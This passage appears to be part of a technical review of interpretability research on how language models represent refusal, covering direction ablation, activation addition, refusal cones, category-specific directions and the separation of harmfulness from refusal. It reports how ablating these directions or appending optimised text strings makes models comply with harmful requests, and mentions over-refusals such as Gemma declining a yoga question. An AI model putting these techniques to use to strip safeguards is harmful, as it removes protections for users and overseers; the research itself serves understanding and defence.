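| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

The scores for knowledge, science and arithmetic barely change, and they rise about as often as they fall, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the loss of refusal. TruthfulQA scores, however, fall in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions are about topics like conspiracy theories and stereotypes, so avoiding falsehoods in the answers may depend partly on the same mechanism as refusal.

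The side effects are small partly because Arditi and colleagues had set a limit on them when choosing the vectors. The benchmarks confirm that this filter worked, but they don't show that every direction whose removal stops refusal could be removed with as little harm.

Benchmarks like these can also miss more specific changes. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tests whether models recognise a prefill, which is an opening someone else wrote for the model's reply. It measures the gap between how often a model claims an ordinary reply as its own and how often it claims a prefilled one. Ablating the refusal direction almost closed this gap in four models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. In Gemma 3 27B, the gap was 2.4 percentage points after this ablation, compared with 14.7 to 19.9 points after ablating any of ten random directions. In a fifth model, Qwen3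 14B, ablating a random direction reduced the gap about as much as ablating the refusal direction did.

In most of these models, then, the direction seems to affect something besides the decision to refuse. But refusing and disowning a prefill may not be entirely separate abilities, since a model could disown a harmful prefill partly because it would normally have refused to write it.

### A replication with random directions

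In June 2026, Leung repeated the experiments on models small enough for a graphics card with 8 GB of memory (*Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, 2026). Leung added a random-direction control for each intervention and set the criteria for success in advance. Ablation had to lower the refusal rate on harmful prompts by at least 50 percentage points, and to at least 25 points below the rate with a random direction. Addition had to raise the refusal rate on harmless prompts by the same margins.

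Qwen2.5 1.5B met the standard easily. Leung computed the vector from one set of prompts and measured these refusal rates on others:

| Test | No intervention | Refusal direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, harmful prompts | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Addition, harmless prompts | 16% | 84% | 9% |

A second run with newly sampled prompts gave similar results. Ablating the refusal direction left the refusal rate at 12%, compared with 100% when the random direction was ablated. Adding the refusal direction raised the rate to 94%, compared with 19% when the random direction was added.

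The addition control is the more convincing of the two, since ablating one random direction removes so little. *From Behavior to Mechanism* found that ablating a random direction still changed the text of most replies, but had little effect on the behaviour under study.

A stronger control removes several random directions at once. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that ablating up to ten random directions left refusal rates unchanged in Qwen3 8B and 14B. In Qwen3 1.7B, however, it raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 22% to 45%. Ablating the difference-in-means direction raised that share to 80%, so the choice of direction still mattered, but some of the effect in a model this small may come from the disturbance caused by ablating any direction.

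Leung also tried Gemma 3 1B, which refused only about 40% of harmful prompts before any intervention. This was below the 50% minimum Leung had set for a meaningful test, so the result is not evidence for or against a refusal direction in that model. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, Leung concludes that one direction is enough to move the model between refusing and complying, but does not conclude that the model stores refusal along a single line.

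### Why zero may be the wrong target

A projection of zero differs from the harmless average, which was −1 in the two-dimensional example. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to replace an activation with its average over a dataset rather than with zero, because zero is an arbitrary value for an activation.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, apply this idea to the refusal direction. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. If refusal depends on how far an activation has moved from the harmless average rather than from zero, the right function of the activation is affine.

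Their method starts with ordinary ablation and then puts back a chosen amount of the direction, which they control with a number α. They want the edited activations to match the harmless average when α is 0 and the harmful average when α is 1. Ablation leaves every projection at zero, so the α = 0 condition means adding back the harmless average's own component. Going from α = 0 to α = 1 must then cover the whole distance between the averages, which is r at its full length. If m is the average harmless activation, this gives

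v′ = v − (r̂ · v) r̂ + (r̂ · m) r̂ + α r

For the prompt at (2, 1), ablation gives (0.8, −0.6). Adding back the harmless component, −1 × (0.6, 0.8), gives (0.2, −1.4), whose projection is −1. Setting α = 1 then gives (3.2, 2.6), the same point as in the April version of the addition experiment. Plain ablation leaves out the last two terms of the formula, and activation addition leaves out the middle two.

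The correction is small here because the harmless average's projection is close to zero. If the two averages had projections of 19 and 24 instead of −1 and 4, they would still be 5 apart, but ablation would move a typical harmless prompt's activation by 19, possibly to a region where the model has never had an activation.

Something like this seems to happen in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. When Marshall and colleagues ablated the direction, the model produced strings of random characters. With the corrected formula and α = 0, it wrote coherent text and complied with the harmful request. They inspected the activations and found that plain ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. A failed ablation therefore doesn't show that a model has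 no direction controlling refusal. In the 13 models of the original experiment, the limit on side effects would have excluded any direction for which zero was this far from normal.

Marshall and colleagues tested the method on ten open models, with Llama 3 70B judging whether each reply was a refusal. They edited a single layer near the middle of each model, which they chose based on the results. In Llama 3 8B, α almost completely determined whether the model refused, for both harmful and harmless prompts, but only at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5. These values overshoot the two averages by half the distance between them. The method also controlled refusal better than activation addition did in the other models, though in some of them no method fully controlled it.

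This shortfall bears on whether a single direction controls refusal. For a given α, the corrected formula gives every activation at that layer the same projection. If refusal depended only on that projection, the model would refuse harmful and harmless prompts equally often. Any remaining difference must come from other information in the activations. Later layers may use that information to write the refusal direction back in, which would fit the view that one direction ultimately controls refusal, or the information may affect the output through other directions. Marshall and colleagues suggest that their vectors may be imperfect or that ablation leaves some information behind. They tried a more thorough erasure method in preliminary experiments, but it didn't help and often made control worse.

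### What the experiments leave open

Neither intervention shows what the direction represents, so Arditi and colleagues allow that it may represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. If a model refuses because it first detects that a request is harmful, erasing its representation of harm would also stop the refusal, and inserting that representation would also cause one.

In their April post, Arditi and colleagues use principal component analysis to argue that refusal is one-dimensional. At the last token, the first component alone separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, and after a certain layer it matched the difference in means. They call this strong evidence, but it shows only that one direction separates the two sets of prompts, not that the direction represents refusal. When two groups of prompts are far apart, the direction between their averages will usually be the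 direction of greatest variation, whatever the difference between the groups is. French and English prompts could give a similar result.

The refusals caused by adding the vector are a little more informative. Gemma 7B declined to describe the benefits of yoga and warned that the poses could strain the body. In the April post, the same model refused to list machine learning books on the grounds that doing so would be unethical and potentially harmful. Such explanations would be expected if the vector made the model represent harmless requests as dangerous. But refusals in safety training often include a warning about harm, so a vector that represented only the decision to refuse might produce the same text.

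## The case that several directions carry refusal

The experiments with the difference-in-means vector do not show whether other vectors also control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (ICML 2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues used optimisation to search for such vectors. They report finding regions of directions that control refusal, and several directions that seem to control it independently of each other.

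### Two tests, and vectors built to pass them

Wollschläger and colleagues first define a refusal direction by its effects. Adding more of it to the activations should steadily raise the probability of refusal. Ablating it should make the model answer harmful prompts that it used to refuse, without changing its behavior on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues used similar measurements only to choose a candidate from a fixed list of averages, whereas Wollschläger and colleagues use these tests to build the vector.

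The method starts with a random vector and improves it by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the vector slightly in whatever way most reduces an error score. The model's weights stay fixed. The score rises if the model still refuses harmful prompts under ablation, still answers harmless prompts when the vector is added, or replies differently to harmless prompts under ablation.

The first two parts of the score measure different things, because a direction can be sufficient for refusal without being necessary for it. Ablating a vector trained only to cause refusals made Llama 3 8B comply with 20% of harmful requests. When the training balanced that aim with making the model comply under ablation, the figure was over 80%.

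On JailbreakBench, ablating the optimised vector worked about as well as ablating the difference-in-means vector. The success rates on harmful requests, as scored by a judge model, were within 2.3 percentage points of each other in all seven models they tested. The optimised vector had fewer side effects, which is clearest on TruthfulQA, the benchmark on which Arditi and colleagues had found the largest losses:

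| Model | TruthfulQA score, no intervention | Difference-in-means vector ablated | Optimised vector ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The loss is smaller with the optimised vector in every model, by 40% on average. So refusal can be removed without some of the damage that ablating the usual direction causes. The extra damage may come from other differences between the two sets of prompts that the averages pick up. But every model still loses something, so refusing and avoiding falsehoods may share part of a mechanism.

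None of this requires more than one direction. The optimised vector could simply be a cleaner estimate of the direction that difference-in-means finds roughly.

### Refusal cones

The evidence for several directions starts with what Wollschläger and colleagues call a concept cone. They look for a set of perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N such that every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

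passes both tests. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. The λs can't be negative because a negative amount of a refusal direction would work against refusal. During training, they draw random directions from the cone and apply the same error score to them and to the vectors at its edges, which tend to fail first.

They check a finished cone by ablating 256 directions drawn from it, one at a time. They report cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which come from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The worst directions in a cone become less effective as its dimension grows, so there is no sharp limit on the number of dimensions. Performance drops noticeably beyond four dimensions in Gemma 2 2B, and it drops faster in the smaller Qwen2.5 models than in the larger ones. The smaller models may have room for fewer separate directions,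 since the residual stream has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter one.

The directions in a cone don't all work on the same prompts. For Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues ablated several directions from the four-dimensional cone, one at a time, and counted a harmful request as successful if any ablation got the model to comply. More requests succeeded this way than when they ablated a single optimised direction and sampled the same number of replies, though the advantage disappeared with many tries.

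However, a model with a single refusal signal would also have a cone of directions that pass the addition test. Suppose the later layers produce a refusal whenever the projection onto w = (0.71, 0.71) is high. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with w, so adding either of them, or any mixture of the two, raises the projection onto w. With five dimensions, five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine similarity of 0.45 with w.

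The ablation results are harder to explain this way. If an activation is (5, 5), ablating (1, 0) leaves (0, 5), which halves the projection onto w. In the five-dimensional case, ablating one of the five vectors removes only a fifth of the projection. That could be enough to stop a borderline refusal, but probably not a confident one, unless the effect builds up as the ablation is repeated at every layer.

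### Why perpendicular directions can still affect each other

Ablating a direction v can change the projection onto a perpendicular direction r in later layers, even though it doesn't change that projection at the point of the edit. Suppose the next layer adds twice the component along v to the component along r. An activation with 3 along v and 1 along r would leave the layer with 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 along r. Ablating v first would reduce this to 1.

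Wollschläger and colleagues found that perpendicular refusal vectors can influence each other in real models. They trained a refusal vector to be perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector and measured each vector's cosine similarity with the activations on 128 harmful prompts. Ablating either vector reduced the other's cosine similarity in later layers. The two could therefore be earlier and later stages of one mechanism.

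They then set a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer,

cos(activation, λ) = cos(activation with μ ablated throughout, λ)

and the same is true with λ and μ swapped. In other words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the activations express the other, even through later layers. In practice, they add a penalty for any such change to the error score, so the vectors they find meet the condition only approximately. They don't apply the penalty in the last tenth of the layers, where it would restrict the model's output too much.

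They found several refusal directions that were independent, in this sense, of the difference-in-means vector and of each other. Each removed refusals better than a random vector did, although the later ones were less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions at once kept raising the success rate. Ablating four or more together worked better than ablating the difference-in-means vector, though the gains diminished beyond four. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no such gain, so the independent directions seem to contribute separately to refusal.

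An optimised direction might also lie in a part of the activation space that no real prompt reaches. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for strings of text that suppress the first independent direction when added after a harmful request. These strings got past the model's refusals 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. The search also rewarded replies that opened compliantly, so the strings may have worked partly in other ways, but they show that text alone can change how strongly the direction is active.

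The same results suggest that the independent directions are not separate routes to refusal. Ablating the difference-in-means vector should leave them close to their normal strength, because the training required it, but most refusals stop. The independent directions therefore usually can't sustain a refusal without that vector. Ablating the first independent direction leaves the difference-in-means vector at its normal strength, but the model answers about a third of harmful requests. Both results would be expected if the directions contribute to a later signal that has to reach some level before the model refuses. The independence condition compares two directions only with each other, so it wouldn't detect a third one that depends on both.

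Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that they trained all their vectors towards the same replies, which they had generated by adding or ablating the difference-in-means vector. Training towards these replies may have kept the search from finding mechanisms that produce a different kind of refusal.

### Directions for different kinds of refusal

Models may refuse requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 categories of refusal. These also include requests that are incomplete, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person, as well as harmless requests that it wrongly refuses. For each category, they computed a difference-in-means vector from 32 prompts that the model refused and 32 harmless prompts that it answered.

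In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between refusal directions from different categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling noise can't explain this, since directions computed from separate samples of the same category had average similarities above 0.95. The safety categories were closer to each other than to the categories for inability or missing information. But the topics of the prompts also differ between categories, which could make the directions differ even if the refusals had a common cause.

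Joad and colleagues tested whether the directions also control different behaviour by adding each one while the model answered 200 prompts. Half of the prompts called for a refusal, and the unmodified model refused 50% of the prompts in each half. A judge model then classified the wording of refusals on a smaller set of 25 harmful prompts per direction. The table shows four of the directions. Each cell gives the refusal rate on the prompts that called for a refusal, then the most common type of reply in the smaller set and its share.

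| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests | 100%; harm (100%) | 99%; harm (80%) | 94%; harm (100%) |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 98%; inability (100%) | 92%; unclear request (40%) | 97%; inability (84%) |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 100%; inability (100%) | 88%; harm (48%) | 96%; harm (64%) |
| Incomplete requests | 92%; unclear request (76%) | 65%; unclear request (60%) | 50%; not a refusal (60%) |

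In Gemma, the choice of direction mostly affected how the model worded its refusal. Harmful requests that would normally get a reply about harm instead got one about the limits of a text-based program or about not understanding the question. In the other two models, the wording depended less on the direction. An exception is the direction for incomplete requests, which did not change the refusal rate in Qwen.

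Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control over how often the model refuses. Their main figures are weak evidence for this, because most are close to 100%. In Gemma, the refusal rate on harmless prompts was also above 90% for every direction. If an intervention makes the model refuse nearly everything, we can't tell from it whether the directions would have had different effects at lower strengths. In their tests of weaker interventions, the non-safety directions raised refusals a little more gradually but followed the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals.

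Ablation gave less uniform results. On harmful prompts that the models normally refused, ablating a single category's direction reversed 0% to 14% of refusals in Gemma, 14% to 39% in Llama and 1% to 74% in Qwen. When Joad and colleagues instead ablated one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories, they reversed 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. This supports the view that the categories share much of their mechanism, which one vector can still remove if it is computed from varied enough prompts.

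The low figures for single categories are puzzling. The direction from general harmful requests reversed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, whereas Wollschläger and colleagues' difference-in-means vector raised the success rate on harmful requests to 79% in the same model. Joad and colleagues also write that ablating the direction from general harmful requests removed most safety refusals and left about 30% to 50% of the non-safety ones. That is hard to reconcile with 1.8% unless few of the refusals tested were safety refusals. If the 30% to 50% figure is right, it is some of the best evidence that non-safety refusals depend on something besides the usual direction.

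### Shared features behind different directions

Joad and colleagues looked for a common source using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each category, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones.

A small core of features ranked highly in all 11 categories, while many others ranked highly in only one or a few. These specialised features seem to correspond to particular styles or subjects, such as brief replies about not understanding or disclaimers about legal advice. Combining the top features for a category gave a vector close to that category's direction, with average cosine similarities between 0.85 and 0.97. Adding the average direction of the top ten features also made the models refuse more, while random features had much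 weaker effects. The category directions may therefore be different mixtures of largely the same features.

The features are harder to interpret than this suggests. A language model wrote the descriptions, and it described some shared features as being about harm when they came from one collection of prompts and about the model's limitations when they came from another. The core could represent refusal itself or some mixture of reasons for refusing.

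### Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety

Joad and colleagues' categories differ in topic, which makes their cosine similarities hard to interpret. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem with 213 matched sets of four prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or otherwise unknowable, one asks for something sensitive or unsafe, and the other two are slightly edited versions that the model can answer. All four have the same topic and similar wording. For example, they might all ask how to find the phone number of a different person or organisation.

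The researchers studied Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept only the prompt sets in which all six models refused the first two prompts and answered the others. They then computed a difference-in-means vector for each kind of refusal from the refused prompts and their answered versions.

At the layer where they were most similar, the knowledge and safety directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79, higher than was typical between Joad and colleagues' categories. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the direction halfway between them. This follows from the cosine similarity, so it is not further evidence. Two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of c each have a projection of √((1 + c)/2) onto the halfway direction, which is 0.71 even when they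 are perpendicular.

The matching may not remove every confound. In both pairs, the edit replaces an unusual or sensitive target with an ordinary one, which could make the two directions more similar.

Probes trained on one kind of refusal did not work equally well on the other. A probe trained to separate unsafe prompts from their answerable versions was 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge pairs. A probe trained on the knowledge pairs was 58% to 63% accurate on the safety pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals depend more on a shared component, while knowledge refusals also depend on whether the model can answer the question.

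Son and colleagues propose that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. Near the output, the part shared by the two directions promoted words such as "sorry", while the difference between the directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Adding either direction generally made the tuned models refuse more of the answerable prompts, although the effect was large in Llama and small in Gemma. The parts specific to each kind of refusal also changed the stated reason in a printed example, but the example covers only one matched pair of prompts. Son and colleagues didn't ablate the shared direction to see whether both kinds of refusal stop, which would test more directly whether the two share a commitment to refuse.

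### Counting directions by repeated removal

Iterative nullspace projection is another way to look for several directions. Researchers train a linear classifier to separate two groups of activations, remove the direction it uses, and train a new classifier on what remains. They repeat this until no classifier separates the groups well. Each direction they removed carried information about the difference between the groups.

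Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, compared this method with difference-in-means on five open chat models. Setting the components along the listed directions to zero suppressed refusal less than ablating the single difference-in-means direction. Flipping those components, which moved harmful activations into the harmless group, was about as effective as ablating the single direction. Using only the first few directions kept most of the effect and barely changed the model's predictions of ordinary text.

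Removing more directions didn't give more control. Rocchetti and Ferrara found that setting the components along those directions to zero left the activations between the harmful and harmless groups. This fits Marshall and colleagues' argument that zero can be the wrong target. It also suggests that where an edit puts the activations can matter more than how many directions it uses.

*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) reports 22 refusal directions. The experiment suppressed them one after another on 350 harmful requests and recorded when the model stopped refusing. Requests involving physical harm or harassment required suppressing more directions than some other categories did. This could be because more mechanisms protect against these requests, or because the requests produce a stronger refusal signal that takes more steps to suppress.

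We also can't conclude from the number 22 that refusal has 22 dimensions. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) proves that the count from a closely related method depends on how the same information is arranged. Suppose S is the property of interest, N is unrelated noise, and the activation is (S, N). Removing the first coordinate removes S completely, so the count is one. If the activation is (S + N, N) instead, subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives S exactly, so the best readout lies along (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves the component along (1, 1), which is proportional to S + 2N and still carries information about S. The method therefore needs a second round, although both activations contain the same single property.

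### Several directions, one decision

All of these findings could also be explained by several vectors influencing a single decision, much as Arditi and colleagues guessed that different harmful requests produce the same signal. Researchers would then find many directions that cause refusals, with different geometry and different effects on wording, even though the model has only one way of deciding.

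*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes two directions that changed a model's activations differently but had indistinguishable effects on behaviour. Adding one made the activations for wrongly answered questions look more like those for refusals, while adding the other produced activations dominated by the opening words of a reply. Cosine similarities between directions are therefore weak evidence about how many controls a model has.

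Whether one direction is enough may also depend on the model family. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) looked for the main axis along which safety training changes activations more on safety-related prompts than on other prompts. This axis had an average cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.86 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.50 in Qwen2.5 7B. The refusal direction seems to capture less of the effect of safety training in the Qwen model.

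To separate the two readings, researchers could find a direction for each of two kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with fraud and declining to answer questions about fictional people. If a separate mechanism controls each kind, ablating either direction should stop only its own kind of refusal. If both kinds depend on one shared decision, ablating a single direction later in the model should stop both, and adding either of the earlier directions during that ablation should no longer cause a refusal. The amounts added would have to be small enough to keep refusal rates well below 100%, so that any differences are visible.

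Joad and colleagues' mixed direction is the closest thing so far to that later direction, since ablating it reversed 70% to 87% of refusals. But Joad and colleagues didn't add the category directions while the mixed direction was ablated. Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions would suit the same test. If adding one of them to harmless prompts still causes refusals when the difference-in-means vector is ablated, the model has at least a second way to refuse, even if ordinary harmful requests rarely trigger it.

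## The case that harmfulness and refusal are stored separately

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their vector represents refusal, harm or something else. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that chat models represent harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal separately, at the last post-instruction token, immediately before the reply. On this account, the tendency to refuse forms while the model processes the template that follows the instruction.

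Zhao and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They began by removing the post-instruction tokens from harmful AdvBench prompts, so that the model had to reply straight after the instruction:

| Model | Refusal rate with post-instruction tokens | Refusal rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

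They suggest that the models may not form a refusal signal until they reach the template. But all three models still refused most of the requests without it. Removing the template also makes the input unlike those in their chat training, which could itself weaken refusal. The drop in refusals is a good reason to look at the two tokens separately, but it is weak evidence about what each one represents.

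### How activations group at the two tokens

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues looked at harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused.

At each layer and token, they computed the average activation for ordinary refused harmful prompts and for ordinary answered harmless ones. They then gave each exception the score

s = cos(activation, refused harmful average) − cos(activation, answered harmless average)

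If an activation has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the refused harmful average and 0.6 with the answered harmless one, s is 0.1, and the prompt counts as closer to the refused harmful group. On average, the exceptions fell as follows:

| Prompts | At the last instruction token | At the last post-instruction token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Closer to refused harmful prompts | Closer to answered harmless prompts |
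| Harmless, but the model refused | Closer to answered harmless prompts | Closer to refused harmful prompts |

In all three models, the activations grouped by harm at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the template, although in Llama 2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers. Zhao and colleagues also tried the neighbouring tokens. The last instruction token was the only one where accepted harmful instructions and refused harmless ones both grouped by harm in every model.

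The refused harmless prompts came from XSTest and included "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" These prompts share alarming words with dangerous requests, so the activations at the last instruction token seem to reflect more than vocabulary.

The answered harmful prompts are harder to interpret, because Zhao and colleagues seem to have used different ones at the two tokens. For the instruction token, they could use prompts that the model answered without the template, which were plentiful in AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The models refused almost everything in those collections with the template, so the researchers also used SORRY-Bench, whose 44 types of request include some that models often answer. If those requests were milder, they might have looked more like harmless ones at either token.

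Individual prompts also vary a lot around these averages. Zhao and colleagues used a similar score from the instruction token to classify individual prompts, and correctly identified 94% of the harmful prompts that Llama 2 had answered, but only 59% of those Llama 3 had answered and 55% for Qwen2. They acknowledge that zero may not be the right cutoff for the score.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports a different pattern at the final token in Llama 3.1 8B. The model received harmless tasks involving alarming material, such as analysing the sentiment of a violent sentence. At layer 12, the activations mostly grouped by task, so the harmless prompts that the model refused lay among answered prompts for the same task and not with the refused harmful requests. A measure of how distinct groups are, which runs from −1 to 1, reached 0.45 for the tasks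 but never exceeded 0.17 for refused and answered prompts within a task.

The refusal signal may still have been present. At layer 17, the vector from answered to refused harmless prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the usual refusal direction, so the refused prompts had probably shifted partway along that direction while staying in their task's group. Comparing whole activations can miss such a shift when the prompts differ in other ways. However, ablating the usual refusal direction reduced over-refusal less than it reduced refusals of harmful requests, so the two kinds of refusal may not depend on exactly the same signal.

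### The harmfulness direction

The harmfulness direction is also a difference-in-means vector, from harmless prompts to harmful ones, but Zhao and colleagues compute it at the last instruction token. They compute the refusal direction at the last post-instruction token, using refused and answered prompts. The refused prompts are mostly harmful and the answered ones mostly harmless, so the two vectors come from much the same prompts and differ mainly in the token at which they are computed. Whether the names fit therefore depends on what the vectors do in experiments.

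Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction added and up to 100% with the refusal direction. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models base refusal partly on harmfulness, but that a stronger harm signal isn't always enough to make them refuse.

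The two vectors point in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. For comparison, the average cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.57 for the activations of refused prompts and −0.14 for those of answered prompts.

The similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that in Llama 3.1 8B the two are most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. Arditi and colleagues also took their refusal vector for the earlier Llama 3 8B from layer 12. If the two models are similar, the standard refusal direction comes from near the layer where refusal and harmfulness are hardest to separate. The claim of separate storage would then apply much better to the late layers than to the vector that most ablation experiments use.

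Chua and colleagues report cosine similarities of only 0.05 to 0.17 between the two directions through most of Qwen2.5 7B. Yet when they compare five model families, each at a layer chosen by their own method, they describe the directions as most entangled in Qwen and Mistral. These results are hard to reconcile, but both are consistent with the separation varying between models.

The work on refusal cones showed that two perpendicular vectors can both affect the same decision, so a low cosine similarity doesn't prove that the harmfulness and refusal vectors represent different things. To show that they do, researchers need a case in which adding one vector has a different effect from adding the other.

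### Asking the model whether a request could cause harm

Zhao and colleagues designed such a case, which they call the reply inversion task. It works as follows:

1. They take a harmless instruction, such as a question about how to "kill the lights" in a room.
2. They write that the user wants to do this, and then ask whether the prompt could cause harm. The model should reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
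3. Without any intervention, the model should reply "No", because the instruction is harmless.
4. They add the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction and check whether the answer changes.

On an ordinary prompt, both vectors lead to a refusal, so the reply can't show whether the model now treats the request as harmful or is only more inclined to refuse. The inverted question separates these explanations. If the model treats the request as more harmful, it should switch to "Certainly", a word that normally opens a compliant reply, whereas if it is only more inclined to refuse, it should stay with "No".

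In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction moved the answers towards "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally kept them at "No", and subtracting it tended to produce affirmative answers. The researchers also ran the task on harmful instructions, for which the correct answer is "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. They got similar results with Llama 3 and with other wordings. They had to adapt the question to each model because some models ignored it and answered the original request.

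Zhao and colleagues added the two vectors at different tokens, which is a flaw in the comparison. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the inverted question, but they added the refusal direction to every token, including the template's, because it had almost no effect when restricted to the instruction. A vector added just before the answer could directly favour the word "No", even if it also made the model represent the request as more harmful. The "No" therefore doesn't prove that the model's representation of harmfulness was unchanged.

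The refusal direction did very little at the tokens where the harmfulness direction changed the answer, which is useful evidence that the two are stored separately. Zhao and colleagues also computed harmful-minus-harmless vectors at several tokens near the end of the prompt and added each before the inverted question. In both Qwen2 and Llama 3, the vector from the last instruction token changed the most answers. All of these vectors came from the same contrast and were added in the same place, so the difference must come from the token at which they were computed. Vectors from the template may simply not work well at instruction tokens, but the result is still better evidence than the original comparison.

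Results on the task also suggest that harmfulness isn't a single direction. Zhao and colleagues computed a vector for each category of harm and subtracted each in turn while asking Qwen2 about requests involving hate, harassment and violence. The model answered "No" every time when they subtracted the hate, harassment and violence vector or the adult content vector. It answered "No" only 32% of the time with the political campaigning vector, and 52% with the average over all the categories.

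The refusal directions for these categories were more alike than the harmfulness directions. For hate, harassment and violence, the refusal direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with those of the other categories, compared with 0.6 for the harmfulness direction. Differences in topic may explain some of this gap, because the last instruction token varies from prompt to prompt while the template stays the same. But we would also expect such a gap if many kinds of harm led to one refusal signal, as Arditi and colleagues guessed.

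Harmfulness and refusal could be stored separately even if one direction controls refusal. Harmfulness could be an earlier signal that usually acts through the refusal direction. Researchers could test this by adding the harmfulness direction while ablating the refusal direction. If harmfulness acts only through the refusal direction, the model should keep answering.

### A test on four models

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, September 2026) examines which information the refusal signal depends on in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B (from the Allen Institute for AI) and GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering.

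In GPT-OSS, the harmfulness direction at the instruction token had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the refusal direction at a later token, which extends Zhao and colleagues' finding to a reasoning model. When both directions were taken at the instruction token, their similarity was 0.977, but Reblitz-Richardson discounts that result as nearly tautological because both vectors came from overlapping sets of prompts. Within the model's written reasoning, the similarity was 0.49. The size of the separation in GPT-OSS therefore depends heavily on where it is measured.

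The causal evidence comes from OLMo. Reblitz-Richardson wrote pairs of requests with similar wording, one harmful and one harmless, such as a request for help embezzling an employer's money and another for help managing it honestly. The experiment ran both requests and copied activations from one run into the other. It then measured how far the projection onto the refusal direction moved. Copying only the part of the activations that lay along certain directions showed how much those directions contributed. The results for 23 pairs were:

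| Part of the activations copied | Change in refusal projection |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.083 |
| Three directions for moral content | 0.028 |
| The harmfulness direction alone | 0.026 |
| The moral directions, with harmfulness removed | 0.013 |
| Three random directions | 0.0005 |

The harmfulness direction had a much larger effect than the random directions, so the refusal signal in OLMo seems to depend on harm. The harmfulness direction also had almost as much effect as all three moral directions together, which is why Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on harm and little other moral content.

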